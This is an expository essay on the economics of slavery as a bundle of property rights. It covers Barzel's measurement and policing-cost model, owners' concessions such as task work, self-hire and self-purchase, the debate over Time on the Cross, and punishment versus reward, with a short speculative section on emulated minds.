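# Property rights of slaves, the cost of measuring effort, and emulated minds

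## Slavery as a bundle of rights, and why an owner might leave some to the slave

The property-rights analysis of slavery, a line of research in economics, compares what the law allowed slave owners to take with what they could actually get, and tries to explain the gap. In the American South, the West Indies and other slave societies, a small but steady number of slaves bought their own freedom. This is puzzling because the law in these places gave owners almost unlimited power and seldom gave slaves any rights, so a slave did not legally own even the money he paid with. Yoram Barzel (2012), in the *Introduction* to his book on property rights, observes that no law or authority prevented an owner from keeping both the money and the slave.

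Few slaves bought their freedom. Engerman (1973), in *Some Considerations Relating to Property Rights in Man*, cites an estimate that in Cuba in the 1850s, when the practice peaked, at most six slaves in a thousand could have done so in a year, and he calls the number in the United States trivial. But owners quite often let slaves keep some income from paid work in their spare hours or from food grown on plots allotted to them, though the owners could lawfully have taken that too.

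Kindness or guilt may explain why some owners left rights to their slaves. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, set such motives aside and assumed an owner who wants only to be as rich as possible, which makes it harder to explain why he would give up any rights. Barzel's answer is that finding out what a slave can do, and making sure he does it, costs money. When it costs enough, an owner can end up richer by leaving some rights to the slave.

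### Legal rights and economic rights

The argument relies on two meanings of "right" that people don't usually distinguish. In *Economic Property Rights*, Barzel and Allen (2023) define a legal right as a person's authority under the law to make some choice about a thing, and an economic right as the person's actual ability, in expected terms, to make that choice. "Expected" is meant statistically, so the strength of a right is the probability that the choice takes effect. Barzel's earlier *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* defined an economic right as the ability to gain from an asset by consuming or exchanging it. Under either definition, an economic right is what someone can expect to get from an asset, whatever his legal position.

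Legal and economic rights can exist without each other. American states had laws on the treatment of slaves, but no slave could testify against his master, and in some states a black person could not testify against a white man at all. *Life in the Gulag*, a property-rights comparison of slaves and Soviet prisoners, concludes that these laws had no bearing on how much masters spent on their slaves' upkeep. The laws therefore gave slaves a legal protection but almost no economic right. A slave had no legal right to his savings, but he had an economic right to them for as long as he could expect his owner to leave them alone.

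Barzel and Allen also allow for natural rights, meaning claims that people hold under God, nature or the norms of their society. A slave's claim to his own body and labour is one of these, and the economic analysis does not weaken it. "Slave" and "owner" name legal positions, and explaining why an owner gained from an arrangement does not justify him. In *Slavery*, a chapter of his book, Barzel (2012) states that forced slavery began with theft, the capture of free people. According to a history of the subject on Econlib, an economics website, almost all the classical economists who wrote about slavery at length thought it inefficient, and they usually condemned it on moral grounds as well.

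### How one asset can have several owners

An asset is usually a collection of attributes, separable features that each yield some value, and different people can hold different ones. Barzel and Allen's example is an office photocopier. The firm legally owns the machine. It also has a service contract, so the repair company gains or loses with the quality and cost of its servicing. The manufacturer is liable for certain kinds of damage the copier may cause. The employees print their Christmas letters on it without any legal right to do so, but preventing them would cost the firm too much, which makes them part owners in the economic sense. The firm could restrict access to the copy room, and this might be worthwhile if private copying became excessive. How much the employees get out of the machine therefore depends partly on the cost of restricting access.

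Barzel and Allen write this down as a grid for each person. The rows are attributes, indexed *j*, and the columns are things one can do with them, indexed *r*, such as using them or keeping others out. The entry \(b^{n}_{jr}\) is the probability that person *n* succeeds in doing *r* with attribute *j*. In their invented example of a plot of land with minerals under it, the legal owner's entry for using the minerals is 0.6, a second person's is 0.1 and a third's is zero, and some of the minerals belong to nobody.

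The law of slavery, read literally, would fill the owner's grid with ones and the slave's with zeros. Barzel and Allen use the notation for presentation and do no calculations with it, so the numbers shouldn't be treated as precise. But the notation is useful for identifying the rows in which an owner's actual number fell well short of one.

### The attributes of a worker

A worker's attributes include time, strength, care, knowledge, health and consumption. Barzel explains in the chapter on slavery that a free worker's contract transfers a narrow set of attributes, usually for a short period, whereas forced slavery gave the owner extensive rights for the slave's lifetime. The owner could enforce some of these rights much more easily than others.

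An owner could easily measure slaves' working time by ringing a bell at dawn and counting heads. He could judge a person's strength roughly by looking, and more accurately after a season's work. Care was harder to measure because the effects of carelessness appeared late and sometimes never. If a ploughman was rough with the mule, nobody noticed the damage until the mule went lame. Knowledge was even harder to measure, since a blacksmith who kept a trick of the trade to himself left no trace.

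Slaves partly controlled their own health. Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist who travelled through the South in the 1850s and whose reports supply much of Barzel's evidence, described slaves who hid their pills and claimed to have swallowed them, because they did not want to be well enough to go back to work. Consumption belongs on the list because what a slave ate and drank affected what he could do the next day, so an owner would rather he bought flour than the whiskey he might prefer.

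### Why effort is hard to measure

Measurement cost is the cost of finding out how much effort, ability or quality someone supplies. Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982) introduces the idea with an orange. A buyer can weigh an orange easily and accurately, but wants juice and flavour, which the skin hides. *Economic Analysis of Property Rights*, by Barzel and Allen, adds that a shopper who squeezes the oranges and picks the best one at the common price gets value that the seller failed to charge for, so the seller never fully owned that orange.

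Hours of work are easy to measure, like the weight of the orange, but effort is hard to measure, like its juice. Effort is how hard a person works compared with how hard he could, and an onlooker can't observe either. Output is visible, but it also depends on strength, tools, soil and weather. A field hand who has hoed half as much as his neighbour may be idling, or he may have had stonier rows. He usually knows which, but he has a reason to blame the rows even if he was idling.

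An owner can have someone supervise the work as it is done (economists call this monitoring inputs) or check the result (monitoring output). Supervision has to be continuous because, Barzel argues, a slave whose only incentive is the whip will stop working as soon as the whip is out of sight. Olmsted saw something close to this. When an overseer on horseback reached one end of a line of workers, those at the other end put down their tools until he turned back towards them. Checking the result takes less watching, because the threat of punishment for a shortfall still holds when nobody is there. But the owner then has to inspect quality too, since people who work to a count are likely to skimp on whatever isn't counted.

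Barzel found a case in Olmsted where the same job was done sometimes by the task and sometimes by the day. Women on a plantation were burning off a field to kill the seeds of weeds and rice. Ordinarily each hand had a certain number of small plots to burn in a day. This time unusually heavy rain, among other things, had made the work harder in some places than in others, so the women were working by the day under a driver, a black foreman who walked among them to see that they left nothing unburned. When the owner came to inspect, he judged the burning good enough but told the women they were lazy. He said they had covered no more than a quarter of the ground they usually covered in task work.

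That quarter is a poor measure of how the change of method affected the pace, because wet ground slows burning under any kind of supervision, and the comparison rests on one owner's idea of what was usual. The reason for the change is more informative. A fixed count works while the plots are alike. Once the rain had made them unequal, a given number of plots no longer stood for a given amount of work, and somebody had to go back to watching. The driver supervised the quality of the burning, and the owner walked over the ground to check on the driver. Together they secured the quality, but the work slowed.

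### What an owner might leave to the slave

If an owner can tell whether a slave has delivered a set amount, he can let the slave keep whatever remains. This residual gives the slave a reason to work quickly or well that doesn't depend on an overseer. It follows a general principle in Barzel's work, that losses are smallest when the person most inclined to vary an attribute controls it and takes the resulting gain or loss. The memorial essay *Yoram Barzel* (Candela 2024) illustrates the principle with barbershops, which Candela knows through his father, a barber and salon owner. Part of a barber's skill is knowing what each client wants, including which conversations to avoid. The salon owner can hardly measure that, so many shops pay barbers a share of the takings instead of a wage.

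A barber agrees to his share and can leave the shop, but a slave could do neither. He kept only what his owner allowed him or failed to stop him from taking. A concession is a right that an owner could legally withhold but leaves to the slave in practice. The hidden pill and the rest behind the overseer's back were not concessions, because slaves took them without the owner's permission.

Most of the historical evidence comes from three concessions. Under the task system, an owner assigned a fixed quota of work for the day and left the slave the rest of the day. In self-hire, a slave found paid work and handed the owner a regular fee. In self-purchase, a slave paid the owner for his or her own freedom, and the owner then legally freed the slave, an act called manumission. These concessions range from some hours of the day to ownership of the whole person. If measurement cost explains them,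 owners should concede more where effort is more expensive to measure.

### Owners who could look inside

The owner of an emulated mind could perhaps see into a worker's head, which no historical owner could do. An emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes what an economy of such minds might look like, and expects most of them to fear theft of their minds, partly because it could end in slavery. Copying an emulation onto spare hardware produces a second mind with the same memories and habits, whose experiences diverge from then on. Inspection means reading an emulation's internal states directly rather than watching what it does. Hanson thinks that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds, though he also assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for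 anyone to usefully rearrange one beyond a limited set of tweaks. A reset returns an emulation to an earlier saved state, erasing what it has since learned and felt. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time.

Each of these powers seems to address a difficulty that plantation owners had. Inspection might reveal effort itself, whereas Olmsted's planter had only burnt ground to go by. Copies of one worker would start out with the same strengths, so one quota would suit them all. A reset might remove exhaustion, a grudge, or a plan to escape. Whether an owner with all three powers would still have reason to concede anything depends on what concessions were for. If they were only a substitute for measurement, they should end once measurement is easy. If they also drew out something an owner cannot order, such as knowledge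 he does not know to ask for, some might survive. Inspection might not reveal effort in the first place, because an owner could have a complete record of the signals in a brain and still be unable to tell how hard the person was trying.

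## Barzel's model of an owner who must pay to police effort

A free person decides how much to work and how much to consume together, since longer hours buy more goods but use up leisure. An owner decides both for the slave. In his 1977 paper, Barzel asks how hard an owner who cares only about wealth would work a slave, and how well he would feed the slave, compared with what an equally able free worker would choose. He first assumes that the owner can find out and enforce everything at no cost, then adds these costs to the model.

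### Gross product, productive consumption and net product

Gross product is the value of what a worker produces in a day. It rises with the hours worked, but fatigue makes each extra hour add less, until another hour adds nothing. Gross product also depends on pace. A free worker holds back partly to last a whole career, and partly because he wants tolerable work and some energy left for the evening. An owner also wants the slave to last, but he gains nothing from the slave's enjoyment of the evening. He therefore demands a faster pace, so the slave produces more than the free worker in the same number of hours.

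Harder work takes more food and better upkeep. Barzel calls what a person must consume to sustain a given level of effort "productive consumption." Economists seldom separate it from what people consume for pleasure, because for a free person the distinction is hard to draw and rarely matters. The distinction matters to a slave owner because productive consumption is a cost of production.

Net product is what remains of gross product after productive consumption. If \(G(h)\) is the gross product of \(h\) hours and \(C(h)\) the productive consumption they require, then

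\[
N(h) = G(h) - C(h).
\]

The owner keeps \(N\), so he chooses the hours that maximize it. At that point, one more hour would add as much to the slave's upkeep as to his output. The owner stops short of demanding twenty-four hours a day only because he would gain nothing from the extra hours.

A free worker keeps his own net product, but he also values leisure, so he stops working while another hour would still add to his net product. Barzel predicts that he will work fewer hours than a slave, at an easier pace, or both, but doesn't predict which. The free worker therefore produces less than the slave and needs less food.

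### When policing costs nothing

Suppose the owner knows exactly what the slave can do and what he needs to consume, and can enforce both at no cost. The owner then takes the whole net product, and the slave gets only the consumption he needs to produce it. In an invented example, a slave produces 100 a year and his upkeep costs 40, so the owner nets 60. Paying the slave more than 40 would be a loss to the owner, since the slave already works at his limit.

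Suppose a free man of the same ability owns nothing and owes a creditor 60 a year. To pay and stay alive, he must produce 100 and live on 40. The law allows him to work less, but then he could not both eat and pay. Barzel concludes that when policing is free, it makes no difference whether we call this man a slave or free. Barzel treats slavery as an extreme form of poverty. A man who owed only 20 a year would have some room to slow down or eat for pleasure, but that room would shrink to nothing as the debt rose towards 60.

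If the two men are in the same position, a slave could buy his freedom by borrowing. His price would be the present value of the 60 a year that he yields. If lenders would lend against his future labour as readily as against other assets, he could borrow that sum, buy himself and repay 60 a year, working as hard as before. Barzel argues that without policing costs, a slave could always have bought his freedom this way, and involuntary slavery would have disappeared.

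A slave who bought himself would be legally free but would live just as he had before. Neither he nor his owner would gain materially from the sale, so it would happen only if the slave valued legal freedom for its own sake. He would also need willing lenders. Barzel attributes the shortage of credit to the costs of making and enforcing agreements, so on his account the shortage would disappear if those costs did. The more solid part of the result is that owning a person yields no more than a perfectly enforceable debt would.

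Real creditors did not regard owning a slave and holding a large debt as equivalent. In ancient Greece and Rome, and in parts of Africa until recent times, some people borrowed with themselves as security and became slaves when they could not repay. Barzel calls this voluntary slavery. Creditors would have had no need to take possession of debtors if they could have collected just as cheaply from them as free people. Barzel infers that a large debt cost more to police than a slave.

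### Adding the cost of policing

Barzel uses "policing cost" to mean the cost of finding out what a slave can do and needs to consume, and of enforcing those levels of work and consumption. The term is broader than measurement cost. An owner who overestimates what a slave can do, or underestimates what he needs to eat, harms both the slave and himself. An owner who underestimates what the slave can do, or overestimates what he needs to eat, loses money, but the slave works less or eats better.

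Each additional unit of supervision usually recovers less output than the one before. The owner stops adding supervision while some shirking remains, because eliminating the rest would cost more than it brought in. The slave therefore produces less than they could, and the owner must also pay the supervisors.

In the example, suppose supervision costs 15, output under it is 80, and upkeep falls to 38 because the slave works less hard. The owner nets 80 − 38 − 15 = 27, compared with 60 if policing were free. Of the 33 he loses, 15 is the cost of supervision and 18 comes from shirking, which reduces output by 20 and upkeep by 2. The table adds two other things he might try, also with invented numbers.

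| Case | Output | Upkeep | Supervision | Pay to the slave | Owner's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing is free | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Policing is costly | 80 | 38 | 15 | 0 | 27 |
| Owner adds more supervision | 90 | 39 | 26 | 0 | 25 |
| Owner adds pay instead | 90 | 39 | 15 | 5 | 31 |

Watching more closely raises output to 90 but leaves the owner worse off, so he tolerates the shirking. If paying the slave 5 would raise output as much, he pays it. If policing were free, the same payment would only reduce his net, and Barzel remarks that paying a slave would then be a contradiction in terms. A purely selfish owner therefore has a reason to pay a slave only because policing is costly. Whether 5 would buy the extra 10 of output depends on the work and the slave, and the model does not specify this.

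Barzel also uses policing costs to explain where slavery lasted. Suppose the same man, free and working at his own pace, would produce 70 and consume 37, for a net product of 33. In a trade where an owner can net only 27 from him, or 31 with pay, the man is worth more free, so both can gain if he buys his freedom or pays a fee to be left alone. In a trade where the owner can get an output of 90 by spending 5 on supervision, the owner nets 46, which no free man working at a comfortable pace could match. Barzel concludes that slavery endured only where a slave's output, minus the cost of policing it, exceeded what a free worker would yield.

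American slavery roughly fits this. According to the history on Econlib, nearly three-quarters of slaves worked in plantation agriculture, where punishment was generally a cheaper way to motivate people than reward. But slaves also competed with free workers in skilled trades and in southern factories. Barzel writes that slavery was not viable in occupations where supervision was costly. That is too strong, because an owner in such an occupation could still keep the slave and concede something. In the table, the owner does better by paying the slave than by watching more closely.

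### Did slaves produce more than free workers?

Barzel took his main figures from *Time on the Cross* (1974), a statistical study of American slavery by Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that economic historians have argued over ever since. Fogel and Engerman calculated total factor productivity, which is the value of a group of farms' output divided by a weighted average of the labour, land and capital used to produce it. By this measure, southern farms with slaves were 28 per cent more efficient than southern farms without them.

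Barzel attributes the gap to unmeasured effort. The calculation counts people, adjusted for age and sex, but not how hard they work, so if slaves work harder than free labourers, their farms appear more efficient. To illustrate, Barzel assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that a slave works twice as hard as a free worker. That alone would raise measured productivity by about 6 per cent on farms of up to ten people, where few of the workers were slaves, and by about 47 per cent on plantations of more than a hundred, where nearly all were. Large plantations would therefore look much more efficient than small farms even if size brought no advantage.

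Fogel and Engerman had instead credited good management and the superior quality of slave labour. Barzel answered that white slaves would have performed no differently and that freed slaves would not have kept up the pace. The absence of large Southern farms run on free wage labour supports his view. One owner told Olmsted that white men would not stand being driven.

The 28 per cent figure is itself in doubt. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, reviews the dispute, in which he took part by helping to write the main collective attack on the book in 1976. He points out that the ratio measures revenue. Southern and northern farms grew different crops, so Fogel and Engerman added up each farm's output at national prices, and a farm that grew a valuable crop in a good year counted as efficient. Their data came from the harvest of 1859, when cotton yields were unusually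 high but the price did not fall. Gavin Wright, another of the critics, found that slave farms had no advantage over other farms with the same mix of crops. He later showed that the calculation also gave too little weight to the work of enslaved women, and so overstated how much slave farms produced for the labour they used.

Barzel knew of Wright's 1976 essay but kept the figure because, in his view, the critics had not recomputed it comprehensively enough to show that the result would be reversed. Opinion remained divided for decades. According to a leading 1994 textbook, which Weiss quotes in a review essay on *Time on the Cross*, the measure was robust, but many scholars did not know how to interpret it. Weiss also reports a survey of economic historians, published in 1995, in which only 28 per cent of the economists and 35 per cent of the historians rejected the claim that slave agriculture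 was efficient compared with free labour, though some who accepted it added provisos. In 2018 Sutch still found no consensus and thought that the census data probably could not settle the matter.

Wright's objection matters more for Barzel's model than the others do. If the 28 per cent comes from cotton prices and a freak harvest, it is not evidence about effort, and Barzel's prediction loses its best-known support, though it is not refuted. Other evidence for the prediction does not depend on the harvest of 1859. Econlib's history reports an estimate by Roger Ransom and Sutch that former slaves supplied almost a third less labour after emancipation. Women and children left the fields, and the elderly could stop working. Fogel and Engerman had found that slaves worked more than free people in these same ways: they started younger and stopped later in life, and more of the women worked in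 the fields. They did not find that slaves worked longer days. People who cut back this sharply once they could choose had been working more than they wanted to, as Barzel's model implies.

In this dispute, "efficient" refers only to the owner's costs and returns. In the example, the 40 for upkeep is a cost, but the slave's exhaustion is not, because the owner doesn't bear it. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, summarises recent work that does count such costs. By that work's calculations, emancipation reduced output but reduced the costs to the enslaved by much more, for a net gain equivalent to a rise of 4 to 35 per cent in American productivity. The range is wide because it is hard to put a price on enslavement.

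### What owners fed their slaves

Someone who works harder has to eat more, and Fogel and Engerman estimated that slaves' diets contained over 10 per cent more calories than those of free people. Barzel compares an owner who starved his slaves to a truck owner who withheld petrol. Slaves ate mostly corn where free people ate wheat, and sweet potatoes where free people mostly ate white ones. Corn supplied energy more cheaply than wheat, and sweet potatoes were more nutritious than white ones, so an owner looking for cheap nourishment would choose both, whatever the slaves preferred. Barzel adds that we can infer little from a nourishing diet about whether owners treated slaves well.

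Weiss reports that by 1989, after later research, Fogel and Engerman accepted that malnutrition had mainly affected children, and that owners had overworked pregnant women so badly that infant death rates were extraordinarily high. Children too young for the fields needed no productive consumption in Barzel's sense, so an owner who fed people according to the work they did that year would have fed these children poorly. But they were also future workers, and a far-sighted owner would have fed them with that in mind.

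Barzel had already tried to explain the infant deaths by prices. A woman of childbearing age sold for about $400 to $500 and an infant for about a tenth of that, so an owner would spend far more to save the mother. He used this to explain why planters would look after pregnant women well and neglect their babies, as Fogel and Engerman originally believed they did. The same prices could just as easily explain the later finding, since an owner who valued a woman's labour at harvest above a cheap infant might keep her in the field. Because Barzel's explanation fits both accounts, neither gives it much support.

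Higher output and richer diets also have little to do with policing costs. Barzel derives both from the case where policing is free, and notes that they still hold when it is costly. They are therefore evidence about whether owners pushed slaves past the effort that free people would choose. He had to look for signs of policing costs in how owners controlled what slaves consumed.

### Goods in kind and the fight against whiskey

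Owners nearly always provided for their slaves in goods. They housed them on the plantation, gave out clothing at intervals and food usually once a week, and supplied medical care when needed. Giving slaves the same value in cash would have saved the owners some trouble. Barzel thinks they used goods mainly to keep control, since a slave with cash would have spent it on what he liked. A more common explanation is that issuing standard rations is simpler than dealing in money.

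Barzel can use whiskey to compare the two explanations, because drinking pleased slaves but reduced their output. Owners who only wanted to save trouble would not have cared what slaves did with their rations, but Olmsted found that owners cared a great deal. On some of the better managed plantations, the owner gave out food on Wednesdays so that slaves would not have it to trade for whiskey on Sunday. One planter kept a store that sold goods to his slaves at wholesale prices, to draw them away from the grog shops. A plantation manager sold slaves flour for less than he had paid for it, and had a standing offer to buy the land of nearby white liquor sellers for much more than it was worth if they would move away.

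Owners spent money and effort on all this, which is hard to explain if convenience was their only aim. But Barzel claims too quickly to have refuted the simpler account, because weekly rations could have been convenient as well as useful for control. Control of drinking also wasn't unique to slavery. Barzel himself mentions the British truck system, under which employers paid free workers partly in goods and sometimes restricted their drinking. He suggests that drunken absences cost those firms more than they saved in wages, and notes that the workers had agreed to the terms. A slave owner who simply feared disorder on a Sunday night would also have tried to keep whiskey out.

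These cases also show a drawback of letting slaves keep what they earned in their spare time. Owners had no reason to object if slaves spent the money on food. But one owner whom Olmsted met was unsure whether to hire out some of his hands again. They worked hard, he said, but they earned money by overwork, spent it on whiskey, and "got a habit of roaming about and taking care of themselves". Letting them keep their earnings had encouraged effort but weakened his control over what they consumed. The planter with the wholesale store compromised by letting his slaves keep their earnings while influencing what they bought.

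### How much the evidence can bear

Barzel admits that his tests are weak. He writes that finding evidence that agrees with a hypothesis is inferior to stating in advance what evidence would refute it, because a researcher may overlook contrary cases. He concedes that some of his own evidence is of the weaker kind. He adds that it is hard to find data on slavery that are independent of the observations that suggested the hypothesis. He chose which policing methods to discuss by whether he could explain them, and says they are not necessarily the most important ones.

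Barzel suggests that slavery never took hold in northern farming because winter left farmers with little to do, so an owner would have had to feed idle slaves for months. In British Guiana, planters timed the work to harvest two full sugar crops a year, and gave this up when freed workers supplied their labour less regularly. Both cases fit a model in which owners gain by taking away slaves' leisure. But northern states also abolished slavery by law, and Barzel offers no way to separate the effect of winter from that of politics.

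More recently, *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* uses detailed records from 1860 to show that where free and enslaved people lived, and what they earned, varied with local farm productivity, disease and the ease of escape, in different ways for the two groups. The paper explains this with a model in which owners coerce extra labour and assign slaves to whatever work yields the most profit. These owners are close to Barzel's. But the model, like his, assumes that owners pursue profit, and a good fit to the data would support that assumption only indirectly.

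### Owners who enjoyed domination

Adam Smith would have rejected the assumption. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he argued that slave labour is the most expensive kind, even though it seems to cost only the slaves' keep. According to the summary of his lectures in AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith's Jurisprudence*, a free worker does more than a slave in proportion to his upkeep, because the slave's surplus goes to the master and the slave has no cause to take care. Smith attributed slave-owning to pride, writing that it makes a man "love to domineer" and that having to persuade his inferiors mortifies him. Such a man will therefore prefer slaves to free workers wherever the law allows it and the work is profitable enough to bear the expense, as growing sugar and tobacco was in Smith's day.

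Scholars disagree about what this pleasure was. Some connect it to vanity and the wish for esteem. *Domination vs Persuasion* argues that Smith meant the pleasure of seeing other people serve one's ends without having to persuade them that those ends are worth serving. On either reading, the owner gives up part of his potential income to be a master. *The Other Adam Smith, Part 3*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, concludes that appeals to slaveholders' financial interest were therefore unlikely to persuade them to free anyone.

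Slave prices can test whether buyers wanted slaves for pleasure as well as profit. If they did, they would have bid prices above what the slaves' labour could justify, and owning slaves would have returned less money than other investments. Sutch describes the best-known attempt to calculate that return, by the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer in 1958. For men, they estimated 4.5 to 6.5 per cent a year on typical land and over 10 per cent on the best land along the Mississippi. For women, whose children also belonged to the owner, they estimated 7 to 8 per cent. Other investments paid about 6 to 8 per cent or less. Sutch puts the best current estimate for the South as a whole at 6 to 8 per cent. Econlib's history gives 8 to 10 per cent and calls this comparable to the return on capital throughout the country.

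These returns make it unlikely that buyers paid much extra for the pleasure of dominating slaves, at least in the American South between 1840 and 1860, when the region had an active slave market. Owners may still have felt that pleasure. If enough buyers treated slaves purely as an investment, their bids could set the price, and an owner who enjoyed domination would pay nothing extra for it.

Other figures are harder to reconcile with an owner who only wants to be rich. Sutch cites Fred Bateman and Thomas Weiss, who studied samples of manufacturing firms from the 1850 and 1860 censuses. They found that manufacturing in the South earned two to three times the return of southern agriculture, yet only 6 per cent of planters had invested in it. Bateman and Weiss called this irrational. Smith might have said that planters stayed out because a factory gave them less to be master of. But they may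 have known little about running factories or disliked the risk, so the finding doesn't decide between Smith and Barzel.

The two accounts differ about concessions. Barzel's owner pays a slave whenever the payment brings in more than it costs, and in the example he gives up 5 and ends up 4 better off. Smith's owner dislikes persuasion, including payment, so he might forgo the gain of 4 and keep using the whip. If owners were as Smith described them, they would have conceded less than Barzel's model implies, and only when the profit was large enough to overcome their distaste.

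## When owners punished and when they rewarded

Barzel's model does not identify the kinds of work in which an owner gains by paying a slave. Owners mostly used the whip on miners and field hands, and more often gave craftsmen and household servants money, privileges or their freedom. Economists have explained this pattern by the effect of fear on careful work, the mistakes an owner makes when he cannot see who is working hard, and how badly off the worker would be if he refused.

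### Work that needs effort and work that needs care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, divided what a worker supplies into effort and care. Every job takes both, but in different proportions. Ditch-digging is effort-intensive, because no amount of extra care will make up for lost digging. Pruning a vine is care-intensive, because a few careless cuts can do more harm than an hour's rest. Economists distinguish labour-intensive from capital-intensive production in the same way, by how much of one input it takes to replace a little of the other.

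An owner can watch people closely and hurt them when they slow down, or he can offer them ordinary rewards. Fenoaltea argued that pain makes people work harder but less carefully. An owner who wants to be rich will therefore rely on punishment in effort-intensive work and on rewards in care-intensive work.

Part of this argument concerns what psychologists call arousal, a state of bodily alertness that fear and anger increase. Fenoaltea cites research in which anger helped people with physical tasks but not with mental ones. He also quotes a claim that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, a figure that probably comes from wartime interviews that historians now doubt. He has a better example from the Watertown Arsenal, an American weapons factory that introduced new management methods before the First World War. A foreman in the machine shop complained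 that managers often punished men for mistakes. The men became so afraid of misreading the drawings that his own job got harder.

Fenoaltea also argues that a worker whom the owner has hurt may ruin the owner's property out of ill will, and that valuable plants and tools give him more to ruin. Fenoaltea treats nervousness and resentment together as reasons why pain makes workers less careful, but they work differently. A frightened worker may grow steadier once the overseer has gone, which is when a resentful worker may choose to do damage.

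### Mines, plantations and vineyards

Mining is close to pure effort, and ancient states and mine owners used slaves and convicts for it in conditions that Greek writers described as terrible. But some mining jobs required skill. At Potosí, the great silver mine in the Andes, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free.

The gold mines of the Chocó, in Colombia, look like an exception, because owners there freed many slaves. Fenoaltea replies that these were placer workings, where people separate gold from river gravel, and that this takes more care than strength. He may be right, but gold dust is also easy to hide, and a slave who found rich gravel could keep quiet about it. Owners might have offered rewards for either reason, even if fear had no effect on how well people panned.

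It is not always obvious which jobs need care. The technically better arrangement of oars on a galley needed skilled oarsmen, though rowing looks like brute effort and the galley slave is a familiar figure. A navy's choice between free and slave crews also depended on how long its campaigns lasted and whether the rowers had to fight.

Fenoaltea tried to measure how much a careless or resentful farm worker could destroy. American slaves in 1860 worked with about $600 of assets per head, most of it land, which is hard to damage. He calculated that only about 36 per cent was vulnerable, mainly livestock, equipment and buildings. This was roughly $200 per slave, or one-eighth of the price of a prime field hand.

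In Roman Italy, planting a vineyard cost about 2,000 sesterces per *iugerum* (a little over half an acre), roughly the price of an ordinary work slave. One slave could tend five *iugera*, so each vine worker tended plantings worth about five times his own price. Even if every worker had four dependents, the plantings were worth about the price of one ordinary work slave for each person on the estate. Vines and olive trees also took years to replace.

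The treatment of slaves seems to have differed accordingly. Columella, a Roman writer on farming, disapproved of working land with chain gangs and wanted an overseer who could manage men without cruelty. He even advised owners to keep slaves in the infirmary when they were only pretending to be ill. Other owners may have ignored this advice, though. Fenoaltea accepts that the slaves at the bottom of a Roman estate had a harsh life, but his argument is about how owners treated the majority.

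A vineyard also needed heavy digging, and Fenoaltea suggests that established estates may have done better to hire travelling gangs for it. The owner could let someone drive the hired diggers with pain, but driving his own slaves that way would have lost him the goodwill he needed when they went back to the vines. The comparison is useful because both jobs were on the same estate, but a difference in measurement cost would lead to the same division of labour, since a trench is much easier to measure than good pruning.

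Some owners tried to replace the whip with kindness. The Society for the Propagation of the Gospel, an Anglican missionary body, wanted to turn its Codrington sugar plantations on Barbados into model estates held together by affection and mutual obligation. The attempt failed, and in 1827 drivers were still using whips on men and women in the fields. Robert Owen, a British mill owner and reformer, forbade anyone to beat the children in his mills and made high profits every year. Fenoaltea takes this as evidence that sugar work, unlike spinning, required physical coercion. But the two managers were very different, so some of the contrast may be due to Owen rather than the type of work.

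Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred incentive payments to the whip, although mines in the same region did not. This fits Fenoaltea's explanation of why slavery dominated some trades more than others. Free workers would not accept the pain that made gang labour productive, so they could not compete with slaves on plantations. In workshops, slave owners lost this advantage because they had to offer rewards, which any employer could do.

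The same reasoning gives a different answer to Barzel's question about northern farms. Barzel blamed idle winters, which he put down partly to poor indoor light. Fenoaltea points out that Lancashire is further north than any of the contiguous United States, yet its mills ran after dark even before they had gas lighting. Roman slaves also seem to have worked by artificial light. If the indoor work available was mostly craft work, owners could have kept slaves busy all winter without gaining much by threatening them with pain.

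### Punishing the wrong person

Fear is one reason to prefer rewards, and poor information about effort is another. An owner who can't see effort will sometimes whip a slave who has worked hard, and if the whipping injures the slave, the owner has damaged his own property without any benefit. Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, a scholar of law and economics, argued in *Slavery and Information* (2013) that what owners could not observe about a job affected how likely they were to free the people who did it. A small model with invented numbers shows why poor information favours rewards.

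Suppose a slave either works hard or shirks, and hard work causes him fatigue \(e\). The owner sees only a sign of his effort, such as the state of the field at dusk. The sign is wrong with probability \(q\), which ranges from 0 (always right) to ½ (no better than a coin toss). If the sign indicates shirking, the owner inflicts pain \(P\), measured by what the slave would give up to avoid it.

A slave who works hard bears the effort and still risks a mistaken punishment, for an expected loss of \(e + qP\). One who shirks expects to lose \((1-q)P\). He works if

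\[
e + qP \le (1-q)P, \quad\text{or}\quad P \ge \frac{e}{1-2q}.
\]

As the sign gets worse, the threat has to become more severe, because punishment depends less on what the slave did. If the threat succeeds and he works hard, every punishment that the owner carries out is a mistake. Each unit of pain costs the owner \(d\) in lost work and injury, so his expected cost is

\[
\text{cost of punishing} = \frac{q\,d\,e}{1-2q}.
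\]

He could instead pay a reward after a good sign. The reward has to be the same size, \(e/(1-2q)\), but he pays it whenever the sign correctly shows hard work:

\[
\text{cost of rewarding} = \frac{(1-q)\,e}{1-2q}.
\]

Rewarding is cheaper when \(1-q < qd\), that is, when \(q > 1/(1+d)\). If \(e = 6\) and \(d = 4\), pain costs the owner four times what the slave would give up to avoid it, and the two methods cost the same when the sign is wrong one time in five.

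| How often the sign is wrong | Size of punishment or reward needed | Owner's expected cost of punishing | Owner's expected cost of rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 3 | 6.75 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | 15 | 18 | 10.5 |

When the sign is reliable, threatening punishment costs the owner less than rewarding good work, because he seldom has to carry out the threat but would have to keep paying the reward. When the sign is often wrong, he hurts a hard-working slave nearly every third day, and rewards are cheaper. If \(d\) is 1 or less, punishment is cheaper however unreliable the sign is. In the model, therefore, an owner switches to rewards only if he loses a good deal when he hurts the slave.

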